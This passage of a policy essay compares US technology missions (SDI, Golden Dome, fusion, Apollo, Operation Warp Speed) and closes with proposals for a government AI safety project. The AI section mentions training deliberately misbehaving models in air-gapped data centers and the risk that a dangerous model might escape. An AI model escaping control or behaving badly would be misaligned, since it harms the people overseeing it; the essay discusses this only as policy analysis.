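In 1988 Congress's Office of Technology Assessment largely agreed with Parnas. Its report *SDI: Technology, Survivability, and Software* concluded that there might be a significant probability of catastrophic failure the first time the system was used in a real war. Simulated attacks would help find errors, but they could include only the threats their designers had thought of. Brilliant Pebbles later followed the Eastport group's advice by letting each interceptor act alone. The program ended before anyone could learn whether thousands of interceptors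 would work together.

### The X-ray laser dispute

The X-ray laser was a proposed SDI beam weapon powered by a nuclear bomb exploding in space. Just before the explosion destroyed them, rods around the bomb would turn some of its energy into beams aimed at Soviet missiles. Livermore, the laboratory that built the mothballed fusion machine, tested the principle underground. The laser's best-known advocate was Edward Teller, who had co-founded the laboratory and helped invent the hydrogen bomb.

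In 1987 Roy Woodruff, who had resigned as manager of the program, complained that Teller and his colleague Lowell Wood had made "overly optimistic, technically incorrect" statements to senior officials. The Los Angeles Times (1987) reported that promising accounts of the laser had helped Livermore win more federal money.

GAO's *Strategic Defense Initiative Program* (1988) examined Teller's letters about the laser. In December 1983 he told Reagan's science adviser that it was ready for engineering. A year later he told Paul Nitze, the chief arms control negotiator, that a single laser "the size of an executive desk" could potentially shoot down the entire Soviet land-based missile force. He was describing Super-Excalibur, a new concept that nobody had tried in a nuclear test.

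Woodruff drafted corrections to both letters. In the second he wrote that such a weapon was "Not impossible, but very unlikely." Livermore's director, Roger Batzel, preferred that he not send them, and he didn't. Woodruff met both officials and briefed Nitze for about two hours, but left him no written correction.

The auditors found that the laboratory's official statements, including Woodruff's own, were similar to most of the claims he objected to. In a January 1984 memo, Woodruff had described two of three measurements as "in excellent quantitative agreement with predictions," wording at least as strong as Teller's. Other Livermore scientists disagreed with one another about how accurate the claims were.

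But the GAO did not determine whether anyone's claims were correct. It compared them with the laboratory's official statements, which it did not check. It also did not look for official statements about the desk-sized weapon, because the idea was mostly theoretical. Batzel had told a House committee in 1986 that no data supported that claim, though he later added that none refuted it. Wood had briefed the head of the CIA using test results that Livermore later found to be wrong.

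Pete Stark, the congressman who had tried to save Livermore's fusion machine, asked the auditors to retract their report. They refused, according to The Scientist (1989). Their narrow finding was probably right, but agreement with one's own laboratory is weak evidence when the laboratory wants the project funded. Woodruff's pessimism about the weapon has held up well. The government ended the program in 1992 without building one.

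### The Homing Overlay test

The Army's Homing Overlay Experiment, which aimed to destroy a warhead by hitting it, had a more respectable result. Earlier interceptors had carried nuclear warheads because they couldn't get close enough to destroy a target any other way. On June 10, 1984, after three misses, an interceptor found a mock warhead with its infrared sensor, opened a 13-foot net of metal spokes and hit the warhead above the Pacific.

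In August 1993 the New York Times reported that the test was a fraud. *Congress, Soviets Fooled on 'Star Wars,' Paper Says*, in the Los Angeles Times, relayed project scientists' allegation that the military had rigged the test to keep Congress paying. A beacon on the target had supposedly guided the interceptor to it.

GAO's *Ballistic Missile Defense* (1994) found that the target's radar beacon had not guided the interceptor. The interceptor had steered by its own infrared sensor, and the data were consistent with a real collision. *The Homing Overlay Experiment* (2007), an article in The Eagle by the history office of the Army's missile defense command, explains that the target carried the beacon for tracking and safety and that the interceptor had no receiver for it.

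The auditors did confirm that the Army had planned to make a near miss look like a hit in the first two tests, to mislead the Soviet Union and influence arms control talks. The plan had no effect on those tests, and the Pentagon dropped it before the third. Some of the deception equipment stayed on the target but didn't interfere with the interceptor. The Pentagon never told Congress about the plan.

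It also didn't tell Congress that it had made the target easier for the infrared sensor to see. The GAO considered the enhancement reasonable because the engineers were unsure how well the sensor would perform, and concluded that the Pentagon had not misrepresented the test. That conclusion seems a bit generous. An early experiment can fairly use an easy target, but lawmakers who don't know the target was easy will think the technology is more advanced than it is. The Army's history quotes the finding that nobody rigged the experiment, but leaves out both the deception plan and the enhanced target.

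### The case for SDI

SDI's defenders say it helped end the Cold War by convincing Soviet leaders that they couldn't keep up. The Reagan White House called it "a main inducement" for the Soviet Union to negotiate deep cuts in its arsenal. Soviet leaders did take it seriously. At the Reykjavik summit in October 1986, Mikhail Gorbachev offered huge reductions if Reagan would confine SDI to the laboratory. Reagan refused, and the two leaders left without an agreement.

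SDI was a bargaining chip, but Reagan wouldn't trade it. In February 1987 Gorbachev stopped insisting on limits to SDI as a condition for a treaty on medium-range missiles, and the United States and the Soviet Union signed one that December. Soviet experts had been telling him that extra warheads and decoys could defeat a space shield and would cost much less than the shield itself. Pavel Podvig's *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?* (2017), which draws on a Soviet official's papers, argues that SDI mostly complicated arms control. Some historians give SDI more credit for ending the Cold War, but most now think that Gorbachev's own aims and the weak Soviet economy mattered more.

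SDI's defenders have a stronger case in the interceptors that came later. SDI and its successor paid for much of the early work on the upgraded Patriot and on THAAD, a longer-range system, both of which destroy missiles by hitting them. American forces have used both in combat. The Senate Appropriations Committee's summary *Defense, 2027* lists $32 billion for more defensive interceptors. These weapons are valuable for protecting troops, bases and cities against small numbers of mostly shorter-range missiles, but this is not the defense Reagan promised.

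The defense against long-range missiles is much less impressive. The United States has 44 interceptors in Alaska and California, and they have hit their targets in only a little over half of their tests. In a working paper on the early tests, the Union of Concerned Scientists (2019) accepted that the interceptors could hit a target they could readily identify, but noted that they had approached it at as little as half the speed expected in a real attack. Motor problems have delayed the replacement interceptor by 18 months, Novelly (2026) reported in August in *ICBM killer passes two key tests ahead of design review, Lockheed says*.

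### Golden Dome

In January 2025 President Trump revived the idea of a national shield. His executive order called for a defense against all forms of missile attack, including attacks by "peer" adversaries, which means Russia and China. According to Michigan Public's *Trump's proposed 'Golden Dome' estimated to cost $1.2 trillion* (2026), he put the price at $175 billion and expected Golden Dome to be fully operational before his term ends in January 2029, whereas SDI began without a deadline.

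| Estimate | Cost | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| President Trump, 2025 | $175 billion | The system he announced |
| Program head, March 2026 | $185 billion | Ten years of the Pentagon's own design |
| Congressional Budget Office, May 2026 | $1.2 trillion | Twenty years of a system that meets the order |
| The same, without space-based interceptors | $448 billion | Twenty years |

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimates that space-based interceptors would account for about 70% of the cost of acquiring the Golden Dome system it modeled. General Michael Guetlein, who runs the program, replies that outside estimates don't reflect what he is building. He may be right, since the CBO had to invent its own design and its estimate covers a period twice as long as the program's. But the Pentagon refused the CBO's requests for briefings, according to the Arms Control Association's *Golden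 Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026), so the Pentagon is partly to blame for any mistakes in the estimate.

The CBO concluded that Russia or China could overwhelm even the trillion-dollar system, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. The CBO assumed 7,800 satellites to stop up to ten long-range missiles launched at nearly the same time, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Golden Dome Could Cost $1.2 Trillion Over 20 Years, CBO Says*. That is 780 satellites per missile, because satellites circle the Earth and only a few are close enough to a launch site at any moment. Russia has more than 300 long-range missiles on land. If the number of satellites grows in proportion, stopping them all would take over 230,000.

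*Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* (Stein, Lewis and Lair, 2026) likewise treats the constellation's size as depending on which adversary it is meant to stop. Guetlein has told lawmakers that he will not put the space-based interceptors into production if they prove unaffordable (Defense One, 2026).

In September 2026 Guetlein announced a narrower priority, defense against "a coercive decapitation or rogue nation attack." A decapitation attack is a surprise strike on a country's leaders. The first stage, due in 2028, will mostly connect existing weapons. A second stage, due in 2035, will add lasers and other new technologies, almost fifty years after the physicists' report. SDI took nearly eight years to narrow its goal from stopping a massive attack to stopping a small one, while Golden Dome's first stage was narrowed in the same way within twenty months. The order's broader goal is still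 formally in effect, so it is too early to say that the program has abandoned it.

In some ways Golden Dome is more careful than SDI was. Companies developing space-based interceptors compete for prizes totaling $3.2 billion and collect them as they pass tests, much as in the fusion milestone program. By August 2026, twelve contractors had passed the first round, which took place on the ground, and flight tests begin in 2027. The program's first large tests concentrated on software and the links between sensors and weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software* (2026). That is a sensible start, but testers still can't stage the attack that worried Parnas.

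Money is the more immediate problem. In July 2025, Congress approved about $24 billion for missile defense through a budget bill that needed only Republican votes, and the administration hoped to do the same for 2027. By August, Guetlein was warning that there would be no Golden Dome unless Congress made it a priority (Novelly, 2026, *‘There is no Golden Dome’ unless Congress prioritizes funding, general warns*). On November 19, Lawrence (2026) reported in *Appropriators slash Trump’s $17B Golden Dome request in draft bill* that the Republican-led Senate committee thought funding the program through such bills threatened its success. The committee's draft moves $9.4 billion, a little over half of the request, into the ordinary defense budget.

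Congress has not passed that budget, and a stopgap law is funding the government. The program's deputy director, Marcia Holmes, said in November that the stopgap wasn't slowing the work because the program was using money it had already committed, according to DefenseScoop's *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues* (2026). The White House seems more concerned, and has asked Congress to let Golden Dome spend $5 billion more under the stopgap, according to Aviation Week's *Golden Dome, Munitions Funding Protections Needed*.

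## Why some missions stall and others deliver

Golden Dome depends on yearly votes in Congress, as fusion, cancer research and synthetic fuels have. *The Technology Pork Barrel* (Cohen, Noll and colleagues, 1991) examines how this kind of politics affects technology programs. "Pork barrel" is an American term for public spending that legislators steer toward their own districts.

### One clear success out of six

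The book follows six federal programs that were supposed to produce technology for commercial use.

| Program | What the government wanted | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Supersonic transport | An American rival to Concorde | Failure |
| Communications satellites | New satellite technology for industry | Worth the cost, but canceled |
| Space shuttle | A reusable spacecraft that made launches cheap | Failure |
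| Breeder reactor | A reactor that makes more nuclear fuel than it uses | Failure |
| Photovoltaics | Cheap electricity from sunlight | Good technical progress, then deep cuts |
| Synthetic fuels | A substitute for imported oil | Failure |

The economists looked back at each program and judged that only the satellites had been worth their cost. Nobody had formally evaluated the satellite program, but the economists thought this was unnecessary because the program's results had led to innovations worth billions of dollars. Only two of the first five satellites had worked as planned. The economists didn't settle whether companies would have developed the same technology without NASA. If companies would have, the program only made the industry arrive sooner.

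Linda Cohen told the journalist Anne Michaud that research money buys information about whether something will work, so she didn't call a program a failure just because no industry came out of it. If it probably won't work, she said, the government should rearrange the program, which it didn't do in four of the six cases.

By that standard, Cohen counted photovoltaics as a technical success, although there was no large solar industry in 1991. The industry is large now, and solar panels are among the cheapest sources of new electricity. German subsidies and Chinese factories deserve much of the credit, but the American program would still look better in a book written today. Judgments of a research program can therefore depend a great deal on when they are made.

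Clinch River, a demonstration breeder reactor in Tennessee, is the clearest failure. When the breeder program began in the 1960s, its planners thought that demand for electricity would keep growing fast, that uranium was scarce and that ordinary nuclear power was booming, so they expected a breeder industry by 1990. Cohen told Michaud that none of these assumptions still held by 1975. The government kept trying to build the reactor for another eight years while the estimated cost kept rising. To pay for it, officials cut the smaller research projects that might have been useful later.

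### Why failing projects survive

House members face election every two years, and presidents every four. Few of the politicians who voted for a breeder industry in the 1960s could expect to still be in office in 1990. A construction site provides jobs much sooner, and subcontracts can spread those jobs over many districts. Clinch River had subcontractors all over the country.

These jobs make a project hard to stop. *Privatizing Public Research* (Cohen and Noll, 1995) points out that officials, unlike private companies, worry about how cancellation will affect local employment and contractors' profits. Supporters can therefore keep a project going when there is no longer a technical case for it.

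Cohen told Michaud that people who stick to little science projects don't last long, and that the way to get stable funding is to make a project so big that it becomes "a monster in its own right." Managers who learn this lesson have a reason to scale up before the research is finished. Construction may then take money from research, as it did at Clinch River and with the space shuttle, whose cost overruns cut into funding for space science.

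Requiring companies to pay part of the cost is supposed to prevent this, because they will leave a bad project. Cohen and Noll think this may work for small projects. But when companies leave a large one, Congress tends to increase the government's share. The supersonic transport and Clinch River both began with cost-sharing rules that looked binding.

Successful projects have a different political problem because they hurt somebody. A company that receives no subsidy will complain that the government is helping its competitors. Noll (2003), in *Federal R&D in the Antiterrorist Era*, says this is why the government canceled its satellite and photovoltaics programs too early. Both programs had tried several technical approaches at once. This is sensible when nobody knows which will work, but it guarantees that some companies will lose. Officials who want to avoid blame will prefer one project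 that includes the whole industry.

The theory fits the later history of synthetic fuels quite well. The Synthetic Fuels Corporation had started few plants by 1985, so few workers or owners depended on it, and Congress closed it. The tax credit for treated coal benefited 55 plants and lasted until 2007. The theory fits fusion less well. Livermore's mirror machine was the sort of large project that should have been safe, but the government shelved it as soon as it was finished. Perhaps it was vulnerable because construction was over and the remaining jobs were mostly at one laboratory.

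The American Prospect offers counterexamples to the theory. It accepts that pork-barrel politics mattered at Clinch River, but says they play little part in grants from the NIH or DARPA, the Defense Department's research agency. Panels of scientists judge NIH proposals, which makes it harder for a congressman to choose the winner.

DARPA is a less comfortable example. In the 1990s, when it was briefly called ARPA, it ran a program to help defense companies develop technology with civilian uses. The law required open competition, but Congress listed projects, many of them in California, that were to take more than a quarter of the program's 1994 budget. Cohen and Noll report that the program's head persuaded Congress to withdraw the list by paying for the projects with other money, which preserved the competition only formally.

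### The Moon and the ghetto

Politics can explain why governments keep bad projects. It is less helpful for explaining why some problems have defeated good ones.

A month before the Moon landing, The Nation's *Space Is Not Black* (1969) quoted David Eaton, a Washington pastor, who said the $23 billion spent getting there had "stolen money the black man needs for job retraining and schools." Others drew a more hopeful conclusion from Apollo. According to Johnston (2018), Alvin Weinberg, the director of Oak Ridge National Laboratory, coined the term "technological fix" in 1965 for engineering that gets around a social problem. Weinberg thought such fixes could be the basis of a new Apollo project.

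In his book *The Moon and the Ghetto* (1977), the economist Richard Nelson asked why a country that could reach the Moon couldn't provide decent schools in its poor city neighborhoods. Money and political will are part of the answer, but Nelson came to think that much of it is know-how, which has improved enormously in some fields and hardly at all in others. *The Moon and the Ghetto revisited* (Nelson, 2011) contrasts medicine, which can now prevent or cure many diseases that used to kill people, with children's education, which has improved little.

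A larger research budget doesn't necessarily close this gap. Nelson's slides, *The uneven evolution of human know how*, describe teaching as skilled, dedicated work whose results vary from case to case. Teaching often gets worse when a school tries to turn it into a fixed routine. A good teacher can't pass on the whole skill the way an engineer can send the drawing of an improved rocket valve to every factory.

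### Three rules for a technological fix

In 2008, Nelson and science policy researcher Daniel Sarewitz turned this idea into three rules for judging when research is likely to solve a social problem quickly. Their *Nature* article, summarized in ASU News' *Experts detail 'rules' of technological fixes*, compares vaccination with teaching children to read.

Under the **cause-effect rule**, a technology should contain most of what is needed to solve the problem. A vaccine, for example, deals with nearly all the important variables in preventing a disease. The nurse who injects it doesn't need to understand immunology, and it works well even in what Sarewitz and Nelson call "a notoriously dysfunctional health care system." A reading method contains much less of the solution, since its results depend on the teacher, the child and the school.

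The **testability rule** is that people should be able to agree on whether the technology works. Vaccines have had opponents from the beginning, but their effect is hard to dispute when a disease has nearly disappeared. Doctors, parents, schools and insurers can therefore cooperate without sharing a theory of medicine. No method of teaching reading has had results as hard to dispute, and Sarewitz and Nelson found no compelling evidence that reading instruction had become more effective over a century.

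Under the **technical core rule**, research should start from something standardized that already works. Vaccination began more than two hundred years ago with folk wisdom and trial and error, long before anyone understood immunity. Since then, scientists have had a working vaccine to improve. Reading researchers have learned a lot about how children read, but they have no standard technique for new discoveries to build on.

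Sarewitz and Nelson accept research on problems that fail the rules, but they want governments to describe it honestly, as a search for basic knowledge that may take a long time and has a significant chance of failing. That description would have fit fusion in 1951 or cancer research in 1971, though Mary Lasker would have struggled to win public support with it in a newspaper advertisement.

One gap in the rules is that they leave out affordability. Sarewitz and Nelson thought that machines for removing carbon dioxide from the air satisfied the rules, because the machines act directly on the cause of warming and anyone can measure how much they capture. Sarewitz and Nelson were probably right, but removing a ton this way still costs hundreds of dollars.

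In *A formal discussion of the Sarewitz-Nelson rules*, Almudi, Fatas-Villafranca and Sanchez-Choliz argue that the rules are neither necessary nor sufficient for progress. Alessandro Volta broke at least two of them when he invented the electric battery, because he had no solid theory and no standard device to improve. Almudi and colleagues suggest using the rules to screen out unpromising technologies before choosing among the rest.

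To do this, experts would give a technology a score from 0 to 1 on each rule, and a formula would combine the scores. Almudi and colleagues require the combined score to rise with each separate score, to treat the rules as equally important and to be 0 whenever any one score is 0. A simple formula with these properties takes the lowest of the three:

promise = the lowest of (cause-effect, testability, technical core)

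Under this formula, a technology that scores 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2 has a promise of only 0.2, its lowest score. This makes sense if one missing piece can stall everything. But a strict judge might have given Volta a 0, so the formula should guide how much a government invests in a technology but not decide whether anyone may work on it.

### When a measure becomes a target

A mission can have an excellent final test but no good way to measure progress toward it. Two sayings from the 1970s describe what tends to go wrong.

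Goodhart's law is popularly stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Charles Goodhart, an economist who advised the Bank of England, observed in 1975 that a statistical relationship tends to break down once a government relies on it for control. For example, central bankers had noticed that certain measures of the money supply moved with the rest of the economy. When they tried to steer the economy by controlling those measures, banks and borrowers changed their behavior and the relationship broke down.

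The psychologist Donald Campbell, who wrote about social programs, warned that the more officials use a number to make decisions, the more pressure people will feel to corrupt it, and the more it will distort the work it was supposed to monitor. This is now known as Campbell's law. One of his examples was President Nixon's campaign against crime. He thought its main effect was to make police record fewer crimes and list others as less serious than they were.

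The two laws overlap, but Campbell was more concerned with damage to the work itself. If a school teaches only what is on the test, its scores become misleading and its pupils learn less.

A program with a distant goal and a yearly budget is especially exposed to both. Congress wants to know each year what its money has achieved, but decades can pass without a fusion power station or a cure for cancer. Managers can't report only that in every budget request, so they also report a figure that changes from year to year, such as the energy gain at the fuel or five-year survival. The figure may be a good guide at first, but once budgets depend on it, managers have a reason to favor whatever raises it. It may be decades before anyone can compare the figure with the final result.

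Noll describes a case in which this probably happened. The Small Business Innovation Research program gives federal grants to small companies and is supposed to support useful research that investors would neglect. Its success at this is hard to measure, so members of Congress asked for examples of products that had succeeded in the market. An agency can most easily produce such examples by choosing companies that would succeed without a grant. One study found that companies with grants cut their own research spending by about as much as they received. The grants therefore led to little or no additional research, but agencies could still cite the companies' products as successes.

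Apollo had better intermediate measures because the steps NASA reported were parts of the trip to the Moon and back. In 1965 and 1966, astronauts in Earth orbit practiced bringing two spacecraft together, which the crew returning from the Moon's surface would have to do. NASA would have found it hard to fake progress on this and would have had little reason to try, since a crew would soon depend on the maneuver.

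### Apollo and Operation Warp Speed

In May 2020, the American government announced Operation Warp Speed, a program to develop and make COVID-19 vaccines. It and Apollo are probably the missions people cite most often as successes.

| | Apollo | Operation Warp Speed |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Land a person on the Moon and bring him home before 1970 | Deliver 300 million doses of a safe, effective vaccine by January 2021 |
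| Cost | About $25 billion, or very roughly $250 billion today | Roughly $18 billion by the end of 2020 |
| Time | Eight years and two months | Seven months to the first authorized vaccine |
| Science at the start | People had just begun flying in space | Vaccines were old, but no mRNA vaccine was in general use |
| Test of success | Astronauts walk on the Moon and return alive | Trials against a placebo, with tens of thousands of volunteers |
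| Main form of contract | Costs repaid, plus a fee | Development contracts and advance orders for doses |

When President Kennedy set the goal in May 1961, the United States had about fifteen minutes of experience with human spaceflight. But a Soviet rocket had put a person into orbit, and American engineers were already working on the huge engine that would later lift the Moon rocket.

Apollo also had plenty of pork-barrel politics. NASA put its new center for human spaceflight in Houston, whose congressman, Albert Thomas, chaired the subcommittee that handled NASA's budget. Contracts went to companies across the country. This may have helped, because it kept Congress paying for eight years. Apollo still had a purpose during that time, whereas the same interest in jobs protected Clinch River after its purpose had gone. The effect of pork-barrel politics therefore seems to depend on whether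 the mission was achievable in the first place.

Apollo's funding also collapsed, but only after the program had reached its goal. Public interest faded soon after the moon landing, and the government canceled the last planned flights, according to *Moonshots* (Viterbi Conversations in Ethics, 2020).

Warp Speed's seven months also followed about thirty years of research, most of which had attracted little attention. In 1988, scientists proposed mRNA vaccines, which give cells temporary instructions for making a piece of a virus. Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman later found how to modify mRNA so that it could enter a cell without setting off the body's defenses, a discovery the Institute for Progress describes as critical. Other researchers had spent years studying related coronaviruses.

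The government backed six vaccines that used three different methods, and paid companies to start manufacturing before the trials had finished. Officials scaled up prematurely on purpose, as the leaders of the Manhattan Project had. If a vaccine failed its trial, they would throw the doses away. Two of the six never received U.S. authorization. But a month of delay would have caused thousands of deaths and cost far more money than the wasted doses, so the risk was worth taking. The synthetic fuels program had no such reason to scale up early, because the country could buy oil in the meantime.

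The trials gave an unusually clear answer. In Pfizer's, about 43,000 volunteers received either the vaccine or a placebo, in roughly equal groups. Researchers then counted the cases of COVID-19 and found 162 in the placebo group and 8 in the vaccine group:

1 − 8/162 = 95% fewer cases

Warp Speed nevertheless missed its target of 300 million doses by January 2021. By the end of that month, companies had released about 64 million doses of the two authorized vaccines, roughly a fifth of the target. Deliveries reached 300 million around the end of April, a three-month delay that most people forgave.

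It is also uncertain how much credit the program deserves. Pfizer took no development money from it, and Pfizer's German partner had support from the German government. The American government promised Pfizer $1.95 billion for the first 100 million doses, payable only after the company had an authorized vaccine to deliver. A guaranteed buyer surely helped, but Pfizer would probably have made the vaccine anyway.

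Apollo's contracts instead put the financial risk on NASA, which repaid its contractors' costs and added a fee. Cohen and Noll call this arrangement notorious for cost overruns. Later in the program, NASA tied more of the fee to performance. The form of contract affects who pays when something goes wrong, but it can't be what decides whether a mission delivers, since Apollo succeeded mostly by paying for effort and the other mission succeeded partly by paying for results.

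The government was Warp Speed's customer, as it had been Apollo's. Brooks notes in *National Science Policy and Technological Innovation* that people argue least about a federal role when the government will use the result itself. But the government was also SDI's customer, so having the government as the customer isn't enough on its own for a mission to deliver.

Once COVID vaccines were available, people still had to agree to take them. *Deus ex Technologica*, in Issues in Science and Technology, quotes Francis Collins, the departing head of the NIH, as saying he had never imagined that 60 million Americans would still be unvaccinated. Collins wondered whether the country had spent too little on research into human behavior. Axios' *COVID vaccines show the promise — and limits — of technofixes* (2021) said that few future threats will be as open to a single technical solution as a pandemic.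 Vaccines are the model example of a technological fix, yet they depend heavily on trust, so other technologies will probably depend on it more.

### The six missions under the three rules

The table below scores each mission on what people knew when it began.

| Mission | Does the technology contain the solution? | Can people agree on whether it works? | Was there a working core to improve? |
|---|---|---|---|
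| Fusion, 1951 | Yes, if a plant can run cheaply | Yes, by electricity sent to the grid | No |
| Cancer, 1971 | No, the causes were unknown | Yes, by deaths at each age | Partly: surgery and a few drugs |
| Synthetic fuels, 1980 | Yes, the fuel replaces oil | Yes, by barrels and price | Yes, in smaller or foreign plants |
| Missile defense, 1983 | No, the enemy can adapt | No, nobody can stage the attack | No, for a defense of the whole country |
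| Apollo, 1961 | Yes | Yes | Yes, rockets that reached orbit |
| Warp Speed, 2020 | Mostly, if people accept the vaccine | Yes | Mostly: old vaccines, a new method |

The rules work well overall. Apollo, Warp Speed and synthetic fuels score best, and SDI scores worst. The rules also distinguish between missions that failed for different reasons. Fusion lacked only a working core, and it made its best progress after the Soviet tokamak provided something close to one, while cancer researchers had to find out what the disease was.

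Synthetic fuels pass all three rules but still failed when oil became cheap. The supersonic transport would probably have passed as well, since Concorde showed that such an airliner could fly. So a mission is likely to stall if it fails any of the rules, and even one that passes them all needs someone with a reason to pay for the result.

The scores may be biased because anyone who fills in such a table now knows how the missions ended. In 1971, a supporter of the Virus Cancer Program might have given cancer a "yes" on both causes and the working core, since vaccines against viruses already existed. A government that used the rules in advance would need people with no stake in the program to do the scoring, and even they might get it wrong.

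### What hand-picked cases can show

The four missions were chosen because they disappointed people, so they can't show how often missions fail. A writer could find four disappointments among 100 missions whether 10 or 90 of them had failed. The opposite bias affects Apollo and Warp Speed, which people cite because they worked. Cohen and colleagues' six programs are not a random sample either, so "one in six" is not an estimate of how often government technology programs succeed.

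The attention that famous programs get makes this worse. Teich's *Federal Support of Applied Research* argues that ambitious, highly visible programs have dominated the American debate, while quieter ones with better records get overlooked. Some ambitious programs also end before they can fail publicly. In 1972 the Nixon administration collected proposals for high-speed trains, nuclear-powered merchant ships and a campaign against kidney disease, then decided not to request money for any of them. Teich adds that the government cut off most of the alternative energy projects of the 1970s before they could succeed or fail on technical grounds, though critics still counted them as failures.

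A case can show how a failure happens. Clinch River alone shows that a government can keep building something for eight years after the reasons for it have gone, and where the money came from. If the same sequence appears in programs with different scientists, presidents and technologies, it is reasonable to expect it elsewhere.

Apollo succeeded despite pork-barrel politics, and Warp Speed succeeded even though it built factories early, so neither is enough by itself to make a mission fail. Someone who studied only failures could easily conclude that they always do.

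The National Academies' *Government Support for Civilian Technology* made a broader comparison of this kind. A panel set federal successes in farming, computers, medicine and aircraft against the failure of synthetic fuels, and listed seven things that seemed to help:

- close links between researchers and users
- money for spreading a technology as well as inventing it
- stable funding
- little political interference
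- leaving commercial decisions to companies
- shared costs
- avoiding immature technology when time is short

The agency behind the aircraft work shows that a mission can succeed with a small staff. It had fewer than 300 employees as late as 1935 and concentrated on problems that every manufacturer shared, such as engine drag and wing shape.

The list is sensible, but there are too few cases to separate the effects of seven factors. Success may also make stable funding easier to get, so some of the factors could be results of success. Apollo violated at least one of the panel's conditions, since its contractors did not share the cost.

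Some comparisons between missions are fair, although *Are Moonshots Giant Leaps of Faith?*, in Issues in Science and Technology, argues that moonshots are unique historical events, better studied one at a time than as a class. Missions in the same country go through the same budget process, and politicians seeking election respond to jobs in much the same way.

### Studies that do better

The same article describes a more systematic study, by its author and a colleague, of how federal research budgets have changed over many years. Sudden increases tend to fade, after which agencies return to their earlier rate of growth. NASA's budget did even worse after Apollo and now appears to be lower than steady growth would have made it. After Congress doubled the NIH budget between 1998 and 2003, the budget stagnated. More scientists then competed for the money, and the share of grant applications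 that succeeded fell from 30% to 12%. Many young researchers whom universities had hired during the boom couldn't find permanent jobs. The study covers good and bad programs alike, so it avoids the problem of picking cases, but it measures budgets and can't show whether the programs met their goals.

Small grants are easier to study because there are many of them and officials rank the applicants. In *Financing Innovation*, Sabrina Howell (2017) compared companies that narrowly won an Energy Department grant with companies that narrowly missed one. The two groups were nearly the same beforehand, so later differences probably came from the money. An early-stage grant roughly doubled a company's chance of raising venture capital. This result is much better than that of the earlier study Noll cites on the same kind of program, though that study measured companies' research spending rather than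 how they fared afterward. Nobody can use this method on missions, because a program like Apollo has no near-miss to compare it with.

*Energy Research at DOE: Was It Worth It?* (2001), from the National Research Council, may be the most useful study for judging missions. The Council's committee examined 39 energy efficiency and fossil fuel programs that the government had funded since 1978, including many that had achieved little. It estimated that the efficiency projects had produced about $30 billion in benefits, compared with about $7 billion spent on all of the Department of Energy's efficiency research. Most of the benefit came from a few inexpensive improvements to things like refrigerators, lighting and windows. Fossil fuel research roughly broke even, and it had done worse in the early years, when the government was rushing to replace imported oil.

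On these figures, a few small successes paid for the rest of the efficiency program. Judging it only by its failed projects, or only by refrigerators, would therefore give a wrong idea of its value and of how well the government chose research. A mission with one large project can't spread its risk in this way. Nobody has made a comparable list of national missions, so there is still no good estimate of how often they reach their goals.

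## Public AI safety work in the United States, 2023 to 2026

The United States has never had a mission program for AI safety, though people have proposed one since 2023. The government has relied instead on a small testing center, voluntary agreements with companies and, since October 2026, a White House task force.

### Proposals for a state project

In May 2023, the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, proposed that the government compel the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind to cooperate on safety in a joint project. Forecasters at the time expected an early form of human-level AI by 2026. A civilian agency such as the Department of Energy would oversee the project, which would sort AI development into three tiers, much as biologists classify their laboratories.

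| Tier | Work covered | Rules |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Using or extending existing models | Companies carry on as before |
| Orange | Models slightly more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best | Companies disclose their plans in confidence, accept safety tests and outside audits, and don't publish the model |
| Red | The largest training runs | Only in secure data centers that the government owns |

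In the boldest part of the plan, the government would train models far more powerful than any company could afford to train, including some that might be dangerous. The training would happen in data centers with no connection to outside networks. By the time companies could afford such models, the government would have known for years what they could do. Researchers would also deliberately train some models to behave badly, which the foundation considered too risky for a private company.

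The foundation thought this would take several billion dollars, compared with about $24 billion in today's money for the Manhattan Project. That estimate is badly out of date because the largest AI companies now spend tens of billions of dollars a year, mostly on computing. A government that wanted to stay years ahead of them would have to spend more.

The project would scale up early in order to learn, as Hans Landsberg wanted to do with synthetic fuel plants. But a dangerous model might escape, a risk that a failed shale plant doesn't pose. The foundation accepted this risk because it expected companies to build such models anyway. It also argued that if alignment turned out to be extremely hard, the project might at least provide "a non-speculative basis for shutting it all down."

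The foundation acknowledged that the science was also far from ready. OpenAI had recently used GPT-4 to explain what each neuron does in GPT-2, a much smaller model, but only about 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons (0.3%) got explanations that covered most of their behavior. The foundation wanted the government to pay many more people to do this kind of work, and called the data centers, at sites around the country, partly a "jobs program." The jobs would probably help the project in Congress, and would also give it the local support that kept the Clinch River reactor project going after the reasons for it no longer applied.

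Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse's *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* offers more on how to stop. It takes no position on whether the government should take over the development of human-level AI, but proposes ways to make such a project less dangerous if it happens. Congress would give a board of technical experts the legal power to block the training of a new model. The project would set risk limits in advance and halt if it crossed them, and technical staff or leaders could call an emergency pause. Each approach to alignment would have its own team, because nobody knows which approaches will work.

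Hastings-Woodhouse also wants bad news reported quickly. Technical teams would report every quarter, after each specified increase in computing power, and whenever a model showed a dangerous ability from an agreed list. Urgent warnings could go through a channel like the one American intelligence agencies set up in 1959. In its first year, that channel cut the time critical intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one hour.

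These are sensible rules, and no earlier mission had anything as strong as the board. But Hastings-Woodhouse expects that the government would start such a project mainly to reach human-level AI before its adversaries. The board would then have to stop the project just when intelligence agencies were reporting that a rival was catching up. It might not dare to do so, even if it had the legal power.

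In *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter of July 28, 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the American government to back an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the research themselves. This would require cooperation from other countries, which no American agency can order, but it wouldn't require the government to build advanced AI or solve alignment.

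### What the Manhattan comparison leaves out

The historian Alex Wellerstein was tired of calls for new Manhattan Projects long before people proposed one for AI safety. *We Don't Need Another Manhattan Project* (Wellerstein, 2013) mentions calls for one on cancer, cybersecurity and even nutritional supplements. People who make these calls usually mean a large, well-funded scientific effort. But about 80% of the Manhattan Project's money went to the two sites that made the bomb's fuel, and only 4% went to Los Alamos, the main scientific laboratory.

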